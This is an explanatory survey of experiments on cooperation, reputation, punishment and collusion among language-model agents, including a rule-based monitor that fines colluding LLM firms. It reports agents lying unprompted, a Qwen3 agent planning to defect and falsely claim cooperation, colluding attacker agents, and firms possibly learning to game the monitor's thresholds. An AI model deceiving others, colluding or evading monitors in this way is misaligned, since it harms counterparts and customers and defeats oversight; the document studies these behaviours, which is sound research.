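Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to give and never posted a message. The agents it refused still reported it, and others gave to it less often as the reports accumulated. However, its silence made it easier to punish. A donor who refuses a recipient normally risks a bad report from it, but nobody reported the donors who refused the greedy agent, so refusing it didn't endanger their own reputations.

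A harder test included two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the two attackers. Zhu and colleagues say that capable agents compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted fabricated criticism. An agent can check a message directly only if it took part in the encounter described. Otherwise, it has to decide whether to trust the author. The earnings comparison also doesn't show how much cooperation survived, because the regular agents could earn more than the attackers while helping one another less than before.

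Models sometimes lied without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to give. A Qwen3 agent accused a donor of defecting, although the donor had given, and urged future agents to withhold cooperation from it. Witnesses don't gain by lying in the equilibrium Zhu and colleagues describe, so such messages may be errors more than strategies.

Donors, by contrast, have an obvious motive to lie about themselves. When they could post self-reports, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini kept cooperating and told the truth at least 97% of the time. LLaMA told the truth only 15% of the time, and its cooperation fell from 94% to 15%. Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69% to zero. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that it was worth defecting in the first round and claiming to have cooperated, because agents without a history had no reputation to lose yet. Recipients could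 still contradict these lies, but being able to lie was enough to lead some models to defect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still works for most models, although average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%.

### How decentralised is this?

ALIGN has no judge, and agents decide for themselves what to post, whom to believe and whom to help. But the environment does much of what a central record-keeper would otherwise do. A witness always sees the act without error and gets the chance to post. The log attaches each message to the right names, shows everybody the same messages, and never loses or deletes any.

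The system is therefore a form of public monitoring in which the information may be false. Agents can cope with this more easily than with the private monitoring Hilbe and colleagues studied, in which observers missed different acts and gradually came to disagree about everyone. ALIGN's agents may draw different conclusions from the log, but they all know which accusations the others have seen. A market platform that publishes every review but checks none would be a close equivalent, and its users would need to trust it not to hide or edit reviews.

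Reading the whole log also becomes impractical as a community grows. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing the messages outside the prompt and retrieving only those about the current partner. An agent would then have much less to read, but it couldn't tell whether its partner's accusers are honest or whether the partner's past refusals were justified. A larger system would also need to retrieve some records about the accusers and the agents the partner refused.

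Selfish agents don't always need gossip to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues' proof that cooperation fails under private monitoring assumes that no pair meets twice and that a victim's private experience doesn't change how other agents behave. But a fixed group eventually runs out of new pairs, since nine agents can form only 36. If the game continued, victims could retaliate directly or, as Kandori and Ellison showed, spread defection through the group until it reached the cheat, all without a record. The proof therefore fits large populations of strangers much better than small groups that keep working together.

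### Agents that can cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, studied agents that could meet again and choose their partners. Their system, RepuNet, has no common log. After an encounter, each agent updates a written opinion of its partner, along with a score between −1 and 1, and decides whether to keep that partner. Each agent also writes down how it thinks others see it.

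An agent that feels strongly enough about what happened can gossip to one listener of its choice, so neither lies nor warnings automatically reach everybody. The listener rates the gossip from very uncredible to very credible, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how reliable earlier gossip has been. It then updates its opinion and may cut its tie with the agent discussed.

The main experiments used twenty GPT-4o mini agents. Ren and colleagues described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic or community-minded. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a scheme to save electricity, or invested money with one another. The table gives the percentage of agents that cooperated, joined or completed an investment as agreed over the last five rounds.

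| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Without reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Without either | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The altruistic agents alone can't account for these results. Without RepuNet, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 9%, even though half of the agents were supposed to be altruistic. With RepuNet, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time if everyone played equally often. In further tests of the same game, RepuNet raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

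Removing gossip from RepuNet lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. In ALIGN, gossip is the only way for an agent's past to affect how a new partner treats it. RepuNet's agents need other agents' reports less because they can learn from their own encounters and drop bad partners. They also rarely used gossip as a warning. In the energy-saving experiment, about 90% of it was positive.

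The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from cutting ties. In the condition without reputations, agents had no written opinions of each other but could still form and end connections. An agent may also have behaved better because it wrote down how others saw it, regardless of what its partners then did. Separating these effects would require an experiment in which agents form reputations but have to play with assigned partners.

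### Norms that free riders can break

*Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* (Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa, 2026) reports that the norms its agents formed did not withstand free riders. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ALIGN or RepuNet results, because resisting a few defectors under favourable rules is easier than developing a norm that can survive them.

One possible reason is that the norms may not have told agents how to treat those who punish free riders or those who keep helping free riders. Either omission can undermine cooperation, as image scoring and Hilbe and colleagues' simulations showed. ALIGN doesn't state a full rule either, but its prompts tell agents that messages can affect how others treat them, and its five tones give agents a ready-made scale of approval.

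The outcome may also depend on whether free riders can multiply. ALIGN's population was fixed, so its greedy agent remained a single agent however much it earned. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025), described in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), twelve agents played a donation game for twelve rounds, and the better-scoring half survived. New agents then read the survivors' advice and wrote their own strategies. Populations of the same model developed differently between runs, which Vallinder and Hughes attributed to small differences at the start. If successful strategies spread this way, a population whose norm tolerates one free rider in the first generation may have many more a few generations later.

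Cooperators also need to be able to exclude the right agent. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared honest and deceptive agents in two games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperators could stop helping a particular partner, and selection drove the deceivers out. In a public goods game, free riders did better because nobody could deny them a share of the pool, and communication helped the deceivers by letting them make believable excuses. ALIGN's donors and RepuNet's agents can turn away a particular individual, so neither system shows that gossip alone would protect a shared resource.

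Agents may also copy the free riding they see. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in two arbitrarily named groups, had them share points, and tested how they treated members of each group. In all fifteen OpenAI models tested, agents favoured outsiders when the recorded history showed their group doing so. A log full of refusals could therefore do harm even if every entry is accurate, because agents reading it may conclude that refusing is normal. When a candidate's own record conflicted with its group's label, eleven of the models judged it by its record, but the four smallest went by the label. A population of weaker models might therefore punish or help an agent because of its group's reputation, regardless of how that agent had behaved.

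Criticism may limit this kind of copying. In another of Chen's experiments, members of an agent's own group turned against it, and a public reprimand from the rest of the group did more to repair the damage than an apology or compensation from the offenders. If the same is true of free riding, messages that report and condemn a defection would protect a norm better than a list of acts, although a list is fairer to readers who don't share the critic's standards.

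## Paying to punish: public goods games with people and with language models

Cooperators can't exclude a free rider from a shared pool, but they may be able to fine one. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; published in the American Economic Review in 2000), Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would give up their own money to fine free riders. Researchers have since run similar games with language models.

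### People who punish at a loss

The 112 participants were students who played anonymously in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In one condition the round ended there, while in the other, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point reduced the target's pool-stage earnings by 10%, and the punisher paid on a rising scale, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

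Some participants stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others joined a new random group every round. Even in the fixed groups, nobody could follow an individual from one round to the next, because the computer shuffled the list of other players. Punishers had an exact record of the current round, but nobody could build up a reputation. The table shows average contributions out of 20.

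| Groups | Punishment possible? | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

By the backward argument, the option to punish would make no difference if everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too. In the last round, however, 82.5% of players in the fixed groups contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing when it wasn't.

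Players punished a group member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below the average. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings for that round. People also punished free riders in groups that were about to dissolve, when they had almost no chance of benefiting from any change in behaviour. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, since free riding provoked strong negative emotions among cooperators. They found similar results in a second study in 2002.

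### What a fine costs

Many later experiments use a simpler price, in which each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the target. Suppose one of the four players keeps all 20 tokens, the other three contribute all of theirs, and one of the contributors then pays to fine the player who kept everything.

| Player | Everyone contributes | One player withholds 20 | One contributor spends 4 on a fine |
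|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 32 | 44 | 32 |
| Punisher | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| Each other contributor | 32 | 24 | 24 |

The free rider gains 12 tokens by withholding, so the contributors must together spend 4 tokens on punishment to cancel the gain, and slightly more to make withholding unprofitable. Each contributor would prefer that another pay for the punishment.

Even a selfish player might pay the full 4 tokens if nobody else would. If the free rider responds to the fine by contributing in the next round, the punisher gains 8 tokens, so paying is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. But a player who expects someone else to pay does better by waiting. Without coordination, all three may wait, or all three may spend 4 tokens each and together take 36 from the free rider. In the last round, or among strangers, the punisher gets nothing back.

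Punishment is also expensive for the group. The free rider's withholding lowers the four players' combined earnings by 12 tokens, and the fine lowers them by another 16. If the free rider then starts to contribute fully, the group recovers 12 tokens per round, so the fine pays for itself after two rounds. If the fine changes nobody's behaviour, the group loses the 16 tokens and gains nothing. Earnings can fall while contributions rise, so contributions alone don't show whether punishment has helped a group.

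### Punishing the wrong people

Punishment does not raise contributions everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) compared groups from different societies and found that players in some societies often punished people who had contributed a lot. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni write that the amount of this "antisocial punishment" is decisive for whether groups benefit from being able to punish. High contributors tend to give less after being fined.

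Retaliation is one likely motive for punishing high contributors. Although players in these experiments usually learn how many points they received but not who assigned them, a free rider can guess that the high contributors were responsible and punish them in the next round. Grechenig and colleagues cite Nikiforakis's 2008 work on retaliation among the studies that give a less favourable picture of punishment.

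Some players may punish others because they expect to be punished by them. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) allowed several stages of punishment after each contribution decision and found that players didn't punish the more cooperative members in the first stage. They infer that this expectation is the main reason free riders punish high contributors in ordinary experiments, which have only one stage.

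Hiding the punishers' names makes targeted retaliation harder, but it also prevents the group from rewarding those who punish free riders or penalising second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. A public record of punishments would have the opposite effects.

### Models that can choose to have sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would join a group whose members could punish and reward each other. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60% and were split equally among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing other members, and they kept any they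 didn't spend. Each token spent either added 1 token to another member's earnings or took away 3.

The agents saw exact contributions, sanctions and earnings from the last five rounds, listed under agent numbers that changed every round. The prompts explained the rules but included no instruction to maximise individual earnings or to help the group. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

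The table compares the models with the people in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that the design was based on. Free riders are agents who contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | – | 1.66 | – |
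| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
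| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-4o models cooperated more and more. The o1-mini agents increasingly defected and left the group that allowed sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini hardly changed its contributions, whatever the others did. The o1-preview agents and o3-mini at high effort kept switching between cooperation and defection.

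The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The five reasoning set-ups contributed 9.5 tokens on average, compared with 15.4 for the other four models. In their explanations, o1-mini agents often said that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff, while Llama agents wrote about raising the project's earnings and influencing other members.

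The experiment tested models from early 2025, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, contributed more than any of them, so the developer alone doesn't explain the gap. But the experiment doesn't show that other companies' reasoning models would also free-ride, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each had only one run. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, reasoning models gave readily when gossip made giving worthwhile. A model that pursues its own payoff may therefore cooperate well under some arrangements and badly under others.

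Sanctions may not explain why the cooperative models contributed so much. Llama gave almost the same amount as in the main experiment when each punishment token took away only 1 token instead of 3 (18.8 tokens) and when punishing became three times as expensive (18.5). These were single runs, but they suggest that Llama would have contributed without much threat of punishment. The study had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone, so it can't measure how much they helped.

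Unlike the people, all the models rewarded more than they punished. In this game, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. If all seven agents are in the same group, withholding 20 tokens gains an agent about 15.4, so six punishment tokens are enough to deter it. To deter it with rewards instead, the group would have to give each contributor 16 more tokens than it gives each free rider every round, whereas no one has to spend punishment tokens as long as the threat of punishment keeps everyone contributing.

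When agents did punish, the losses could exceed the gains from cooperation. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed enough that each would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round if nobody had punished. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o mini's agents lost about 7.5 tokens per round to punishment, most of what they had gained by contributing.

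### Models that don't respond like people

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested models on almost exactly the game in the worked example. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per contributed token. In one condition, they could also spend tokens to take three times as many from another player, who wouldn't learn who had done it. Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

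The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but slightly lowered those of the models at every size. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each additional token contributed, so a positive number means that high contributors were punished more.

| Parameters | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token |
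|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the models punished high contributors more, while the largest directed more of its punishment at low contributors. Retaliation doesn't seem to explain the punishment of high contributors, because at every model size, players who had just been punished were about as likely as anyone else to punish in the next round. At 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, high contributors received more punishment even in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate, but at 7 billion, low contributors received more in that round. Teo cautions that the pattern is unstable and needs replication.

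Teo also described the same sanction to four of the models as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or "punishment". The results in the table are for "deduction". No label consistently produced more cooperation than the others, but the label strongly affected individual models. The 14-billion model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment". That difference is twice the drop from introducing the sanction. With "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than it did without sanctions. This was the only such gain in the experiment.

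Teo explains the models' behaviour with level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at any higher level gives the best reply to players one level below. According to Teo, a model picks a level that it associates with the type of game and keeps it throughout, while people revise their expectations as they play. Without punishment, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Announcing the last round didn't reliably make the models defect either.

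Fines can't improve the behaviour of a player who doesn't react to earlier rounds, which could explain why they had so little effect on the models. In Grechenig and colleagues' experiments, people who contributed less than average gave about 0.7 tokens more in the next round for each punishment point they received. Or the models may not have recognised the fines. Teo's sample histories, which come from the game without punishment, list only contributions and earnings. If the punishment game used the same format, a model would have had to infer a fine from unexpectedly low earnings.

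In a simpler test, the 32-billion-parameter model behaved much more like a person. When Teo asked how much it would contribute if the others gave a stated amount, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token the others gave, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate when others do. A researcher who used only this test might use the model in place of people in a study of punishment, and then wrongly predict that punishment doesn't work on people. A developer could make the opposite mistake and add fines to a population of agents because fines work on people.

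Teo's results come from one family of models that are small by current standards. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark did defect in the last round, so they may also respond to fines. Anyone who wants to rely on punishment needs to test it on the models that will face it, with the prompts and records those models will receive.

### Punishment in changing populations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) also found that punishment affected models differently. In this donation-game experiment, the better-scoring half of the agents survived to advise newcomers. In one version, donors could also spend some of their resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Over ten generations, this option substantially raised average resources among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, lowered them among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and made little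 difference among GPT-4o agents. All three models are now several generations old.

The Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or a handful of times across all five runs. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters and Gemini agents in 14.29%. Agents rarely have to carry out an effective threat, so Claude's result is what one would expect if the threat of punishment worked. But chance could also explain part of it. Without punishment, three of Claude's five runs developed cooperation and two didn't, and the successful runs had started with slightly larger donations. With so few runs, the effect of better starting strategies that arose by chance could be mistaken for a benefit of punishment.

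Costly punishment is also less necessary in this game than in a public goods game, because donors can simply refuse to help a defector.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026) studies agents who take from a common resource instead of contributing to one. The agents fish in a shared lake, where the stock collapses if they catch too much and they starve if they catch too little. They can pay to punish one another, see how others are doing, and vote on a rule about fishing. Nobody tells them how their catches affect the stock, so they must learn this from experience.

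In simulations of ten agents that followed fixed rules, the fish stock collapsed faster after the researchers disabled punishment in round 15. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so the study doesn't show that punishment helped the models. When they removed the models' ability to learn from one another and to vote, the fishery lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with about 21 otherwise.

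Monitoring in the rule-based simulations was incomplete because each agent could inspect only one randomly chosen peer per round. Even if all ten agents inspected someone every round, a given overfisher would go uninspected in about 35% of rounds. If each agent inspected half the time and punished half the violations it found, the overfisher would escape punishment in 78% of rounds. The language-model agents likewise saw summaries of only a few peers, and judged for themselves whether anyone deserved punishment.

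### When punishers see the wrong number

Punishers in all these experiments had accurate information, although it was incomplete for Gupta's agents. Guzman Piedrahita's and Teo's agents knew every member's exact contribution, and Vallinder and Hughes's donors saw exact donations. Outside the laboratory, an agent may have to decide whether to punish based on a faulty log or a mistaken report.

Grechenig and colleagues tested this with 192 people in Bonn, using the payoffs and punishment price in the worked example. After each round, players saw a number for every other member's contribution. Depending on the condition, that number was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong number from 0 to 20. Everyone knew how accurate the numbers were. The errors were independent, so two players could see different numbers for the same person, which makes this private monitoring.

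Players received 10 extra tokens per round, which they could spend on punishment or keep. Each would earn 42 tokens if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 30 if nobody contributed or punished. The table gives averages over ten rounds. The results for accurate information without punishment come from Herrmann and colleagues' earlier experiment in the same laboratory. The earnings for the conditions without punishment and for 90% accuracy are calculated from average contributions and punishments.

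| Accuracy | Punishment possible? | Contribution | How often players punished | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 9.2 | – | 35.5 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 35.3 |
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |

Even with perfect information, punishment raised contributions by more than 80% but earnings by only about 3%, because the fines used up most of the gains. At 90% accuracy, contributions remained high, but players earned no more than they would have without punishment. At 50% accuracy, they earned about 4 tokens less per round than without it. Inaccurate information did little harm by itself, since contributions were nearly the same in the two conditions without punishment.

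In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, players punished about twice as often when their information about others' contributions was 50% accurate as when it was perfect. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they were less sure who deserved it. At 50% accuracy, fines were also slightly smaller and depended less on how much the target appeared to have contributed. As a result, free riders faced a weaker deterrent and contributors received more undeserved fines.

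Small error rates add up when several people can punish. At 90% accuracy, someone who contributes all 20 tokens has a 27% chance that at least one of the three other players sees a lower number. At 50% accuracy, the chance is 87.5%. A punished player can't tell whether the punisher saw a wrong number or acted out of spite. For each punishment point they received, people who had contributed at least the average gave about half a token less in the next round. This reaction didn't differ significantly with the accuracy of the information, even when players knew that errors were common.

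Ambrus and Greiner (2012) found that earnings fell sharply when contributors had a 10% chance of appearing to be free riders. Grechenig and colleagues recommend high standards of proof, and suggest that groups with poor information may do better without punishment. A system of AI agents could carry out a fine only when two independent records agree, which would reduce false punishments but let more free riders escape.

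In the experiments in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016), putting a central authority in charge of punishment stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups with different arrangements for punishment. The popularity of central punishment depended on how well players could observe one another's contributions and on whether cooperative players were safe from punishment.

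## An outside monitor that fines colluding agents

Sellers who keep prices high together are also cooperating, but at their customers' expense. The threat of retaliation that keeps traders honest can also sustain a cartel, as it did for the American railways, so here the monitor is meant to break up cooperation. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with published rules and automatic fines, and tested it on language models running competing firms.

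### How two sellers divide a market

The experiment uses Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms sell two products, A and B. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total number of units the two firms make. Firm 1 can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2's costs are the reverse. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

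If firm 2 makes *q*₂ units of A, firm 1 earns the most from A by making 60 − *q*₂/2. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units, firm 2 earns the most by making 50 − *q*₁/2. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes about 46.7 units and firm 2 makes about 26.7, which gives a price of about 63.33. The two firms' quantities are swapped for B, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round from both products. This equilibrium is the benchmark for competitive behaviour.

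The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B, and firm 2 does the reverse, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Firm 2 could then cheat by also making 20 units of A, which would raise its profit by 200 and reduce firm 1's by 600. But if firm 1 sees this and both firms compete from then on, firm 2 earns about 356 less in every later round. This threat, called grim trigger, deters cheating when the continuation probability is at least 200/(200 + 356), or 0.36.

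### Do pricing programs punish each other?

The best-known evidence that programs can learn to collude is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The programs in the study set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each possible price will earn in the long run. Without communicating, they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that this punishment sustained the collusion.

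Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of similar programs and found the same pattern. A one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the researchers forced a program to raise its own. The best way to cheat over many rounds, which they calculated, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never tried the profitable ways of cheating.

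More capable programs may find more stable forms of collusion. The 2026 paper *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes newer algorithms that learned much faster and, in some runs, reached collusive prices at which each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's.

Language models can also keep prices high without punishing anyone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market in a pricing game, forced one agent in the copy to cheat, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. The rival punished the cheating in only one of nine untrained set-ups. They also trained small models against different rivals. Two of these earned the same cartel profits when playing their own copies, but only one reacted to price cuts. Prices and profits therefore don't show whether the threat of punishment is keeping them high.

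### From a market signal to a fine

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put their rules in a public file that cannot change during a run. It lists the possible statuses of a firm, the permitted moves between them, and the penalties. A program called the Oracle compares each round's market data with fixed thresholds, without using a language model. It looks for four signals:

- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
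- their outputs stay similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

When the data cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, checks that the rules permit the next step, applies it and records it.

Suppose firm 1 makes 80 units of A and only 5 of B, while firm 2 does the reverse. Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen (2024) found that language models often settled on roughly this split, in the experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate. Because firm 1 sells 94% of all units of A, the Oracle opens a case and the Controller issues a warning. The warning costs firm 1 nothing, but both firms' next prompts show that firm 1 is under review, and firm 1's prompt also includes advice to diversify. In one published example, the review lasted from round 5 to round 11.

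If the split continues, the Controller fines firm 1 first 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%. Firm 1 earns about 1,438 per round, so the fines are about 503, 1,078 and 1,438. One GPT-5 Mini firm in the experiment seems to have gone through all three levels. Its last fine was 1,442, and its fines totalled 3,028.20, which is exactly the sum of 35%, 75% and 100% of 1,442. A firm that still persists can have its production suspended for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

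To recover, firm 1 has to make more B and leave more of A to its rival. To meet the threshold for relief, the larger seller can have no more than about 77% of a product. Two clean rounds earn firm 1 a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Its status then briefly becomes "rehabilitated" before returning to good standing, unless new evidence puts it back under review.

The Controller records every step in an append-only log, so it can't change old entries. The log includes the evidence, any penalty, and the steps that the rules blocked. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules file, so an auditor can check which rules applied. A reader of the log can therefore examine the evidence and disagree with a penalty. But the log is only as accurate as the market data. In the experiment, the simulation supplied this data, so firms couldn't conceal output or sell under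 another name.

### Prohibition and enforcement compared

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the other two, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, their prompts prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, the monitor could fine them.

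The researchers graded each run from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Both firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

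The threat of fines alone was rarely enough to deter the agents. The Controller took enforcement action in all but nine of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Some of the drop in profits therefore comes from the penalties themselves rather than from stronger competition.

The second and third conditions differed in feedback as well as fines. Under enforcement, each firm received a notice every round with its current status, its rival's status and advice to diversify. The prohibition never changed and gave no feedback. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

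The researchers were testing their own framework, and they chose the settings that reduced severe market division in earlier trials. They then fixed those settings and collected new runs for the comparison, which makes it less likely that the result was luck. But they didn't put the prohibition through the same selection, and the enforcement settings might work less well in a different market.

An independent experiment supports this. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices, with a prompt that encouraged them to protect their profits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57 without a regulator, 0.24 with a warning about monitoring, and 0.08 when high prices led to deductions from their profits. Garra didn't tell the agents how the deductions worked, so they could respond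 only to the profits they saw. Adding a third seller that set random prices lowered the average further, to below the competitive level. Each condition had only seven runs.

Fines can also fail. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a test in which a language model called the Warden decided how much to fine two copies of a small DeepSeek model. On a similar profit scale, the average was 0.39 with fines and 0.44 without, a difference well within the uncertainty of the results. The Warden's fines may have been too small to matter, since they were generally a few per cent of profits, compared with 35% to 100% in *Institutional AI*.

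Prohibitions sometimes work. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two GPT-5-mini agents set prices 57% above the competitive level, but 29% below it when told to avoid collusion. GPT-5-mini is also the model whose average tier rose under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' prohibition. The results may differ because an agent setting prices can obey by charging less, while an agent choosing quantities for two products has to work out what counts as dividing the market. In the small DeepSeek model, the instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90.

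### What the monitor measures

The collusion tier depends on how concentrated each product's market is and how specialised each firm is, compared with the competitive outcome. It doesn't use prices. The table applies it to four possible outcomes in the same market. The first column shows how many units each firm makes of its cheaper product and of the other one.

| Units per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
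|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Complete division: 60 and 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Lopsided split: 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 4 |
| Joint cut: 38 and 22 | 70.00 | 1,580 | 0 |

The lopsided split counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. With the joint cut, buyers pay the same high price as under complete division, but the outcome falls in the tier for no evidence of collusion because each firm keeps roughly its competitive mix of products.

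The Oracle has two signals that the tier lacks, but they might not catch the joint cut either. A sudden cut by both firms could trigger the first signal, while a gradual one might stay below its threshold. Similar outputs trigger the second, but the firms' outputs differ by about the same proportion after the joint cut as under competition. Firms that learn what the monitor measures could therefore replace market division with collusion that is harder to detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

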